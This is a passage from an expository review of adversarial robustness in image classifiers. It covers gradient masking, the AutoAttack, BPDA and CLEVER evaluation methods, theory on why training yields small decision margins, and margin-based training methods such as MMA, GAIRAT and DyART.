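where g is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one, and p is the probability of the wrong class. A gap of 200 makes p about 10^−87, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move.

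Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss function. Under PGD with the cross-entropy loss at 8/255, the network appeared to have 90.2% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein then divided its logits by a million, which does not move the decision boundary. The same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling, because it uses the direction of the gap's gradient and the ratio of the gap to its slope.

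AutoAttack's component attacks respond differently to masking. The table shows the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for this network and three others on CIFAR-10. The other three are the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a network from Atzmon and colleagues, and one that uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues. The budget is 8/255 for the first two rows and 0.031 for the rest.

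| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the three attacks that use gradients nearly agree, and Square Attack, which has less information, does worst. Large disagreements between losses, as in the second and third rows, suggest vanishing gradients. One can check for these by counting the zeros in the gradient, or by rescaling the logits and repeating the attack. For the network of Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradient's entries were zero until they rescaled the logits.

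In the last row, Square Attack beats all three gradient attacks, which is suspicious because an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. However, Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on eight of nine MNIST networks, so the pattern doesn't prove masking by itself, and further tests are needed. FAB works with tiny gradients but not with misleading ones. Accuracy under FAB is 79.28%, the same as the network's clean accuracy, so FAB failed on every image the network classified correctly.

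A test with a very large perturbation budget can also show that an attack is failing. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give all these grey images the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can be at most 10%. If the accuracy measured under an attack is higher than that, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

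Evaluators can also test a network on adversarial images made for a related network. One RobustBench entry adds a new type of layer to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the evaluators also used images made by attacking the original network.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

These checks can reveal that an attack is failing, but finding closer adversarial examples often requires an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. If a step in the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The network runs unchanged when it classifies the image, but a smooth function replaces that step when the attacker computes the gradient. If the step changes its input only slightly, the replacement can return its input unchanged.

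*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a defence of this type to a network after adversarial training. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel of the network's internal features over the training set. A new operator before each activation function then blocks variations close to the mean, so that an attacker can't exploit them. But the operator's output is constant inside the blocked range, so the gradient through it is zero there.

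RobustBench lists two networks with this operator, along with the networks to which the designers added it. The fitted attack was APGD with BPDA.

| Original network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Fitted attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to improve the robust accuracy of both networks by one to two points. Under the fitted attack, both modified networks have lower robust accuracy than the originals had under AutoAttack, so there is no longer good evidence of an improvement. There is also no proof that MeanSparse weakened the networks, because all these figures are upper bounds and the originals were tested with a different attack. The leaderboard has a warning for unreliable AutoAttack results, but the larger network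 did not receive it, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a result is accurate.

k-Winners-Take-All had a much larger drop. In this defence, a layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after one more run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. These are attacks that AutoAttack already contains, so in this case extra attempts were enough. RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation that left only 0.16%, but on a different network with the same defence.

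### CLEVER, an estimate without an attack

An attack can only give an upper bound on the margin, so some researchers have tried to estimate a lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It applies the Lipschitz guarantee locally. If L is the steepest slope of the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's within a distance R of the image, then no change smaller than both R and the image's gap divided by L can make the rival win.

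L is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by computing the gradient at random points around the image. The published experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points. CLEVER keeps the largest slope from each batch and fits these maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for maxima that cannot exceed some limit. The fitted limit is the estimate of L, and the score is the gap divided by this estimate.

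If the score were a true lower bound, it could never exceed the size of a successful attack. Weng and colleagues checked this on three ImageNet networks with 100 images. The score exceeded the ℓ2 size of a successful attack for at most 4% of images on two of the networks, and for 15% to 25% on the third, Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They point out that most of these violations were small, but in each case the score was too high to be a guarantee for that image.

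Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that gradient masking can make the error very large. Suppose we add a step to a vulnerable network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This barely alters the image, and the network stays about as easy to attack. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is almost certain to be zero. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as it would if the network's output were constant. The guarantee formally excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps meets this condition without fixing the problem, because random samples almost never land on a ramp.

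Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works and can therefore use BPDA to skip the rounding step when they compute gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two such steps, reducing colour values to three bits and applying JPEG compression. For the class most likely to replace the correct one, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with the reduced colours and 0.115 with JPEG, so masking no longer raised the score. This answers the staircase example only if the evaluator has identified the step that hides the gradients. CLEVER does not detect accidental masking, so a high score may mean either a large margin or a failed estimate.

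## Why does ordinary training leave inputs so close to the boundary?

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes an ordinarily trained network for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%. Nearly every image it gets right therefore lies within 0.031 of the decision boundary in ℓ∞. Photographs of different classes lie much farther apart than this, so the boundary could be farther from the images.

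### How margins change during training

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracks margins during training. The researchers trained a convolutional network for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. After each epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images.

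Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped during the first epoch and then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later, so the network became easier to attack while its accuracy improved. This happened in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the margins were already shrinking while the test error was still falling. The network also had enough capacity for larger margins. When the researchers replaced half of each training batch with images altered by PGD, the same architecture's average margin stayed fairly high and declined only slightly. On MNIST, adversarial training nearly doubled the average ℓ2 margin of a fully connected network, even though the training attacks were limited in ℓ∞.

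The researchers suggest that the cross-entropy loss contributes to the decline in average margin. It penalises mistakes heavily, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and got closer still as training went on. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is classified correctly but has a tiny margin, which lowers the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also saw margins generally decline among correctly classified images.

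The researchers describe a version of DeepFool that linearises the network's probabilities rather than its logits. As the network becomes more confident, saturation would inflate this version's estimates more and more, which would tend to hide a decline rather than create one. A more serious limitation is that the published curves cover only small greyscale images. They claim the same pattern for CIFAR-10 but leave those results to a future version of the paper.

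### Where the boundary is close

An average margin doesn't show in which directions the boundary is close. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured this by restricting the DeepFool attack to chosen sets of directions. They first generated points in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify the points perfectly, and its boundary was close mainly in the direction that separated the classes. The median ℓ2 margin was 2.50 along that direction, 12.36 when the attack could use only the other 99, and 102.0 when it could use only three noise directions chosen at random.

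For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies.

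To test whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies along with the information, so the data must determine much of the pattern, though the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had large margins in those frequencies and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied heavily on fine detail. Fine detail thus adds a little accuracy, but a network that uses it has a boundary close to its inputs in the high-frequency directions. Filtering alone does not make a network robust, because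 an attacker can still change the low frequencies.

In another experiment, a network could separate two classes in two ways. The classes differed slightly along one direction, with one at +ε and the other at −ε. Along a second direction, they alternated in twelve bands with centres 10 apart. A flat boundary across the first direction leaves a margin of at most ε, while a series of parallel boundaries between the bands leaves a margin of up to 5.

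When ε was below 0.2, the network learned the bands. When ε rose above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the flat boundary. At ε = 0.6, this gave a margin of at most 0.6 when 5 was available. The network had learned the wider-margin boundary when ε was smaller, so neither its capacity nor the training algorithm's ability to find that boundary explains the switch. Both solutions reached 100% test accuracy, and changing the random seed made no difference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that let straight lines connect points of the same class without crossing into another class. Yang and colleagues found a similar switch in their chessboard example.

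This sensitivity may help explain why adversarial training works. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed training images mostly in the low frequencies, yet the margins grew most in the high frequencies. Small changes along some directions had led the network to stop using others. Very few images are enough to move the boundary locally. The researchers replaced 100 of a trained CIFAR-10 network's training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels, then continued training. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

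### Accuracy is a poor guide to margins

Selecting networks by test accuracy does not reliably lead to larger margins, because networks with larger margins are not consistently more accurate. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) compared margins with test error in sets of image classifiers with different architectures and training settings. In many cases, large margins did not correlate strongly with low test error, whether measured in the image or in a hidden layer.

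Mouton obtained better predictions with "constrained margins", which measure the distance to the boundary only along the directions in which the data vary most. These directions approximate the ways natural images differ from one another. The improvement makes sense if test images rarely differ from training images in the directions that attackers use. A boundary could then lie very close to an image without causing errors on ordinary photographs, and developers who look only at test accuracy would have no reason to move it.

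### The margin that gradient descent enlarges

These measurements seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that continued training tends to enlarge a margin of homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

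Lyu and Li remove the effect of rescaling the weights by defining

normalised margin = smallest logit margin in the training set / ‖θ‖^L,

where ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all the weights together. They assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and they assume that training at some point reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that every training image is correctly classified. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The loss approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, and the difference between the smoothed and the exact version disappears.

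The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, which sums e^(−q) over the training images, where q is an image's logit margin. If there are N images and the smallest logit margin is q_min, the sum lies between e^(−q_min) and N e^(−q_min). Its negative logarithm therefore differs from q_min by at most log N. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible compared with q_min, so reducing the loss is nearly the same as raising the smallest logit margin.

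Lyu and Li also describe the direction in which the weights grow. Any direction that they approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a logit margin of at least 1 for every training image.

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. The KKT conditions are first-order conditions that the best solution must meet, but for deep networks other points can meet them too, so training may stop short of the maximum. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks.

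For a linear classifier without a bias term, L is 1 and the normalised margin is the smallest score divided by ‖w‖. This is exactly the smallest ℓ2 distance from a training point to the boundary, and earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent maximises it. (The ℓ∞ distance would require dividing by the ℓ1 norm instead, so even here the result does not favour resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.)

In a deeper network, an image's distance to the boundary depends on how steeply the scores change around that image, but the divisor ‖θ‖^L is the same for every image. Lyu and Li relate the normalised margin to this distance by applying the Lipschitz guarantee to the network with its weights rescaled to norm 1. If the normalised margin and the Lipschitz constant of this rescaled network both increase tenfold, the guaranteed distance stays the same.

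Longer training helped somewhat in their experiments. They trained a convolutional network with biases only in the first layer on MNIST, and increased the learning rate as the loss fell. After 38 epochs the loss was about 10^−10 and the normalised margin was 5.65 × 10^−5. After 10,000 epochs the loss was about 10^−882 and the normalised margin was 1.18 × 10^−3, or 21 times as large. Robust accuracy on training images under an ℓ2 attack also improved, but from epoch 935 to epoch 10,000 it improved little or not at all at some attack budgets, while the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold. On test images, the networks had almost indistinguishable robust accuracy at budgets below about 0.2.

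The shrinking margins on Fashion-MNIST are consistent with this theorem, which applies only after the network classifies every training image correctly. Researchers measured the decline over the first 40 epochs, and the network was still making many errors for part of that time. Margins might shrink early and grow slowly much later. But ordinary training stops long before the loss reaches 10^−882, and with a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin had reached only about 1.8 × 10^−4 after 10,000 epochs.

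### Training can converge to a network that is easy to attack

Even unlimited training may not help, because maximising the normalised margin can reduce the distance to the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with two small networks. The training set has d inputs, each with the value √d in one coordinate and zero in all the others. The first half belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. Both networks have one hidden ReLU unit for each training input, which adds to the output if that input is in the positive class and subtracts from it if that input is in the negative class.

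In the first network, the unit for input x_j computes max(0, 2x_j·x/d − 1), which equals 1 when x = x_j. For any other training input, the value inside the brackets is −1, so the unit is inactive and small changes to the input do not affect it. An attacker has to change the input by √d/2 to reach the boundary.

In the second network, the unit computes max(0, x_j·x/d), without the bias. It also gives 1 for its own input and 0 for the others, so both networks have a logit margin of 1 on every input. But all the other units are exactly at the point where they become active. An attacker can raise every unit of the opposite class a little at once, and the small contributions add up. Vardi and colleagues show that a change of length 2√2 moves the output from 1 to −1, whatever the dimension. Half of that change, of length √2, brings the output to zero.

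With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, the attacker needs a change of 27.7 for the first network and about 1.4 for the second. But the second network's normalised margin is about twice as large as written, because its weights are smaller. Balancing the sizes of the two layers in each network, which does not change what either computes, raises that ratio to about 55. Normalised margin would therefore rank the second network higher, although it is about 20 times easier to attack.

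Vardi and colleagues then prove a general result for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They place m training inputs on a sphere of radius √d and require the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the condition is

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

If both classes also make up at least a fixed share of the data, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions is vulnerable, at every training input, to a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m). When the inputs are orthogonal and m is proportional to d, this length does not grow with the dimension. This vulnerability arises at any width and from any starting weights, provided training reaches zero loss. However, a sufficiently wide network of the same type can classify the same inputs correctly and withstand changes of length proportional to √d.

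The proof relies on each hidden unit's weights being a weighted sum of training inputs at a KKT point. It builds the adversarial perturbation from one vector, the sum of the positive training inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this vector has a positive inner product with the weights of every unit that raises the output, and a negative one with the weights of every unit that lowers it. Subtracting a small multiple of the vector from a positive example therefore cannot strengthen the units that raise the output, and it activates the units that lower it together. Adding a small multiple works against negative examples. Because the vector depends only on the training data, it fools any such network trained on that data.

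The orthogonality condition is strict. With 3,072 dimensions, it allows up to 1,024 exactly orthogonal inputs, but fewer than ten typical random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are far from orthogonal when pixel values run from 0 to 1, because the values are never negative. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition to cover only inputs with the smallest logit margin, but in a real network nobody knows beforehand which inputs those will be.

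Their experiments suggest that the effect holds beyond the cases covered by the proof. They trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels, with dimension d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 at d = 1,000). In every setting, at least 92% of the examples had logit margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single direction flipped all of these examples. The change required was much shorter than √d. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally vulnerable.

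A network trained on random labels can't learn anything that applies to new inputs, so these experiments don't show whether the problem also affects networks that generalise well. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that it can. They studied data in clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, where all points in a cluster have the same label. On such data, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks produces classifiers that are accurate on new points but vulnerable to small ℓ2 changes, although much more robust two-layer networks exist. The proof requires the number of clusters to be small relative to the dimension, so it still covers only a simplified kind of data.

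### Changing the activation function

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal replied that this outcome depends on the ReLU. They studied the same kind of clustered data but raised each unit's output to a power, with a correction for the size of its weights. In their analysis, gradient flow then leads to an accurate and robust network. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved such a result for gradient flow on clustered data in a 2025 paper.

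The example of Vardi and colleagues shows how raising each hidden unit's output to a power can help, by keeping many tiny contributions from adding up to a large one. In the second, vulnerable network, the attacker's change of length 2√2 raises each of the d/2 units of the opposite class from 0 to only 4/d, but their total is 2, enough to reverse the decision. If we square the output of every hidden unit, the total is only (d/2) × (4/d)² = 8/d, or about 0.003 for d = 3,072.

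The margin of every training input rises from about 1.4 to √(d/2), or 39.2, which is half the distance to the nearest input of the other class. No classifier can give every input in both classes a larger margin. But we chose these weights by hand, and in this example a useful unit responds to a single training input. The proofs show that gradient descent does not inevitably produce small margins, but they do not establish that the same change would make an image classifier robust, because photographs do not divide into a few nearly orthogonal clusters.

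### How slowly the distance can grow

Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long training takes even when it does lead to the best boundary. They analysed a network with a single input and two ReLU units,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive one. The best boundary is at 0, where both points have a margin of 1. They proved that gradient descent eventually gets there from almost any starting weights that already classify both points with low loss, provided the step size is small enough. However, the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

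Late in training, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, so the boundary approaches the best position, 0, only because the denominator grows. The denominator grows logarithmically, because each step is proportional to the shrinking loss. If the numerator is 1, the denominator must reach 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position. This takes roughly 10^44 steps at the step size of 0.05 used in the researchers' simulations.

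Of 10,000 simulated runs with a standard random initialisation, 2,368 reached a low loss, and in about a tenth of these the numerator was at least 1. This initialisation sets the biases to zero, so a network that starts with the correct signs already has its boundary at the best position. Training first moves the boundary away and then brings it back very slowly. This resembles the early decline and late recovery of margins in the network trained on Fashion-MNIST, though the simulated network is far simpler.

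We estimate from their formulas that a typical successful run is only about 3% short of the best margin after a million steps, and a run with a numerator of 1 is about 8% short. These gaps are too small to explain why ordinary image classifiers have almost no robust accuracy. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they have not proved this. Faster convergence would not help where training leads towards a vulnerable network.

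### Patterns that a small change can reverse

The theorems about gradient descent mostly concern simplified data, but another explanation concerns the patterns in real photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and call a useful feature non-robust if an attacker's permitted changes can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that helps predict the label, robust or not.

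For example, suppose an input consists of 3,072 values. Each is 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The sign of a single value predicts the class only 52% of the time, but the noise largely cancels when all the values are added, so the sign of the sum is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who may move each value by 8/255, or 0.031, can shift the average from 0.02 to −0.011, which reduces the accuracy of the sum to about 6%.

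Goodfellow and colleagues did not explain in their linear account why training would settle on weights that an attacker can exploit. In this example, training settles on those weights because they are the most accurate ones available. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fit this explanation, since the network relied on fine detail that improved its accuracy but also brought the boundary closer.

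Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on labels that look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they chose a wrong class, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network chose that class, and labeled the altered photograph with it. A picture of a dog, with changes too small to notice, might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

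The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when trained with randomly chosen wrong classes. In a stricter version, the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so a network relying on what a person could see in the training pictures would misclassify the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned class.

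In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that not all adversarial examples need contain useful features. He constructed some that fooled one network but were designed not to fool others. When he repeated the experiment with these, the new network did not learn to classify real photographs, because such examples exploit peculiarities of a single network rather than useful features. This limits the explanation but does not refute it, since the original experiment still shows that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks use them.

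In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the labels were random, so no feature could predict the label of a new input. A single small change still flipped the network's predictions on nearly all the training examples. Removing every non-robust feature from a dataset would therefore not guarantee large margins.

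## Does training for larger margins withstand strong attacks?

Cross-entropy loss doesn't measure an image's distance from the decision boundary, so several research groups have added that distance, called the margin, to the loss. Training then requires an estimate of each image's margin and of the margin's gradient with respect to the network's weights, which shows how to change the weights to move the boundary away from the image. Both take a lot of computation for a deep network, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate them. Most of the resulting networks looked robust in their designers' own tests, but stronger attacks reduced the robust accuracy of some to almost zero.

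### Penalising a first-order estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues used the first-order estimate of the margin in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). This estimate is the gap between the correct logit and a rival's, divided by the dual norm of that gap's gradient. The loss adds a penalty of max(0, γ − R_j), where R_j is the estimate for rival class j and γ is the margin the designer wants. An image has no penalty if its estimated margin exceeds γ for every rival class. If the network misclassifies the image, at least one R_j is negative and the penalty is larger than γ. The designer can sum the penalties over all rival classes or use only the largest.

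The method takes little compute because it requires no attack during training. On ImageNet, each training step used about 1.6 times as much compute as a step with cross-entropy alone. Elsayed and colleagues reported better resistance to adversarial examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

As a further approximation, they treat the denominator of R_j as a constant when they compute the weight update, which avoids computing second derivatives of the network. The update then raises only the numerator, the gap between the two logits at the image itself. Scaling up all the logits raises that gap without moving the boundary or changing the recomputed estimate, so training keeps increasing the logits.

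### Training at the nearest boundary point

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), the method of Ding and colleagues, instead updates the network using points at the decision boundary. For each correctly classified training image x, it searches for the shortest perturbation δ* that causes a misclassification. The length of δ* is the margin. MMA then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at x + δ*.

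At x + δ*, the correct class and a rival are tied. Reducing the loss there breaks the tie in favour of the correct class. The network already classified every closer point correctly, and a small enough update does not change that, so the nearest error is now farther away. How much farther depends on the slope of the gap at the boundary:

change in margin ≈ (change in the gap at x + δ*) / (dual norm of the gap's gradient at x + δ*).

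For example, suppose the gap along the shortest path is 1 − 2t after a distance t, which puts the boundary at t = 0.5. An update that raises the gap at that point by 0.1 moves the boundary by about 0.1/2, to 0.55. Multiplying the logits by ten would not move the boundary, because the gap there is zero and would stay zero.

Standard adversarial training attacks every image with the same budget ε, regardless of its distance from the boundary. When ε is larger than the margin, this can shrink the margin. In the example, let ε be 1, so that the gap at the attacked point is −1. If an update changes the gap to 0.53 − 1.33t, the gap at t = 1 improves to −0.8 and the loss falls, but the boundary moves closer, from 0.5 to 0.4. Ding and colleagues proved more generally that, with the gap itself as the loss, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but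 only an upper bound when ε is larger.

Their experiments fit the theory. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 24/255 from the start reached a clean accuracy of only 10.9%, about the same as guessing. When they raised ε gradually over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4%. They also estimated the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images after training with each method. With adversarial training at ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% with MMA.

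MMA gives each image its own ε by storing a perturbation length for every training image. It runs PGD with the stored length and then searches along the direction that PGD found for the point where the decision changes. The distance to that point becomes the image's new stored length. The loss for a batch is the sum of three parts:

1. the cross-entropy loss on misclassified images, without any perturbation;
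2. one third of the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified images, also without perturbation;
3. two thirds of the cross-entropy loss at x + δ*, for correctly classified images whose margin is below a threshold d_max.

The second part is included because, without it, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding δ*.

Ding and colleagues' MMA network, trained with d_max = 32/255, had a clean accuracy of 84.36% and a robust accuracy of 47.18% at 8/255. Standard adversarial training at 8/255 gave a robust accuracy of 46.47%. The difference was larger at 16/255, where MMA reached 18.9% and standard training 12.3%. These figures come from 320 PGD attacks per image, ten on the network itself and the rest on the 31 other networks in the study. A gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

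These PGD attacks were still too weak. RobustBench lists an MMA network with the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.44%, almost six points lower than under PGD. That gap is much larger than MMA's lead of 0.7 points over adversarial training. The PGD attacks did not overestimate every network's robustness by this much. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for accuracy and robustness, Ding and colleagues measured 52.92%, and RobustBench gives 53.08% at the nearly identical budget of 0.031.

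### Weighting images by how easily PGD flips them

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT, 2020) that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial training image. As training goes on, more images become hard to attack, and these could dominate the updates at the expense of the few that are still vulnerable. GAIRAT uses the same attack as standard adversarial training but gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

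It measures closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly. With at most K steps, one of the proposed weights is

ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

which the algorithm then rescales within each batch. If λ is zero and K is 10, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1, and an image that changes class after five steps has a weight of 0.5. An image that withstands all ten steps has a weight of 0.00005, so it practically drops out of training.

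κ is a crude stand-in for the margin. In one of the GAIRAT experiments, PGD took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in the same direction already reach the edge of the budget, so a larger κ may mean that the attack had trouble finding an error, and not that the boundary was farther away. PGD also follows the steepest rise in the loss, which need not lead to the nearest boundary.

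In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that GAIRAT reached 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. They acknowledged that it did less well against some other attacks.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the GAIRAT network on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplied its logits by ten before computing the attack's loss. This rescaling doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but robust accuracy was only 43.89%. The same rescaling weakened the attack on a network trained with standard adversarial training, so that network's lowest accuracy came without it. GAIRAT thus went from seven points ahead of standard adversarial training to about three points behind.

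Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients. But PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a stronger gradient should not matter unless the original one was too small for the computer to represent. A change in the attack's direction is a more likely explanation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the image towards all wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If the strongest of nine wrong classes leads each of the other eight by 0.3 in logits, it accounts for 14% of the push. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the lead to 3 and the share to 72%, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

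### Enlarging the smallest margins first

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) checked whether a step of adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images in the batch. For two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, they computed how fast the margin of every correctly classified image in a batch would grow or shrink in the next step of adversarial training. Among the images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other. Although the algorithm computed the step by attacking these same images, increasing the margins of some reduced the margins of others.

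Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), tries to reduce this conflict by favouring the images with the smallest margins. To the ordinary cross-entropy loss it adds λ times a cost for each correctly classified image with margin R:

h(R) = e^(−αR) / α if R is below a cutoff r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss rises faster as R shrinks, so increasing a small margin lowers the total loss more than increasing a large one by the same amount. DyART uses a modified version of FAB to find the nearest boundary point. The weight update then uses the formula from the MMA example, which divides the change in the gap at the boundary point by the slope there. MMA treats this divisor as a constant, so it moves each image's boundary in a useful direction but gives the images the wrong relative weights. Xu and colleagues compute the divisor for each image and prove that the formula also holds in ℓ∞.

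FAB normally has to approximate a separate boundary for each rival class. To avoid this, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth function of all the rival logits z_j,

(1/β) log Σ e^(β z_j),

which is never smaller than the highest one. The boundary that results is therefore never farther from the image than the true one, and enlarging the distance to it raises a lower bound on the margin. Each search takes 20 iterations. Because the method needs correctly classified images to start from, the first ten epochs use ordinary training.

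In a single step on the ordinarily trained network, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% among images within 4/255 of the boundary. The exponential loss can explain little of this improvement. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and the cutoff r₀ to 16/255, or 0.063. The loss weights an image with margin R in proportion to e^(−3R), which falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff. The most vulnerable images therefore get just 1.2 times the weight of those near the cutoff. The cutoff distinguishes between images more sharply, since those beyond it get no weight, and the slope in the divisor may do so too.

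### Separating classes inside the network

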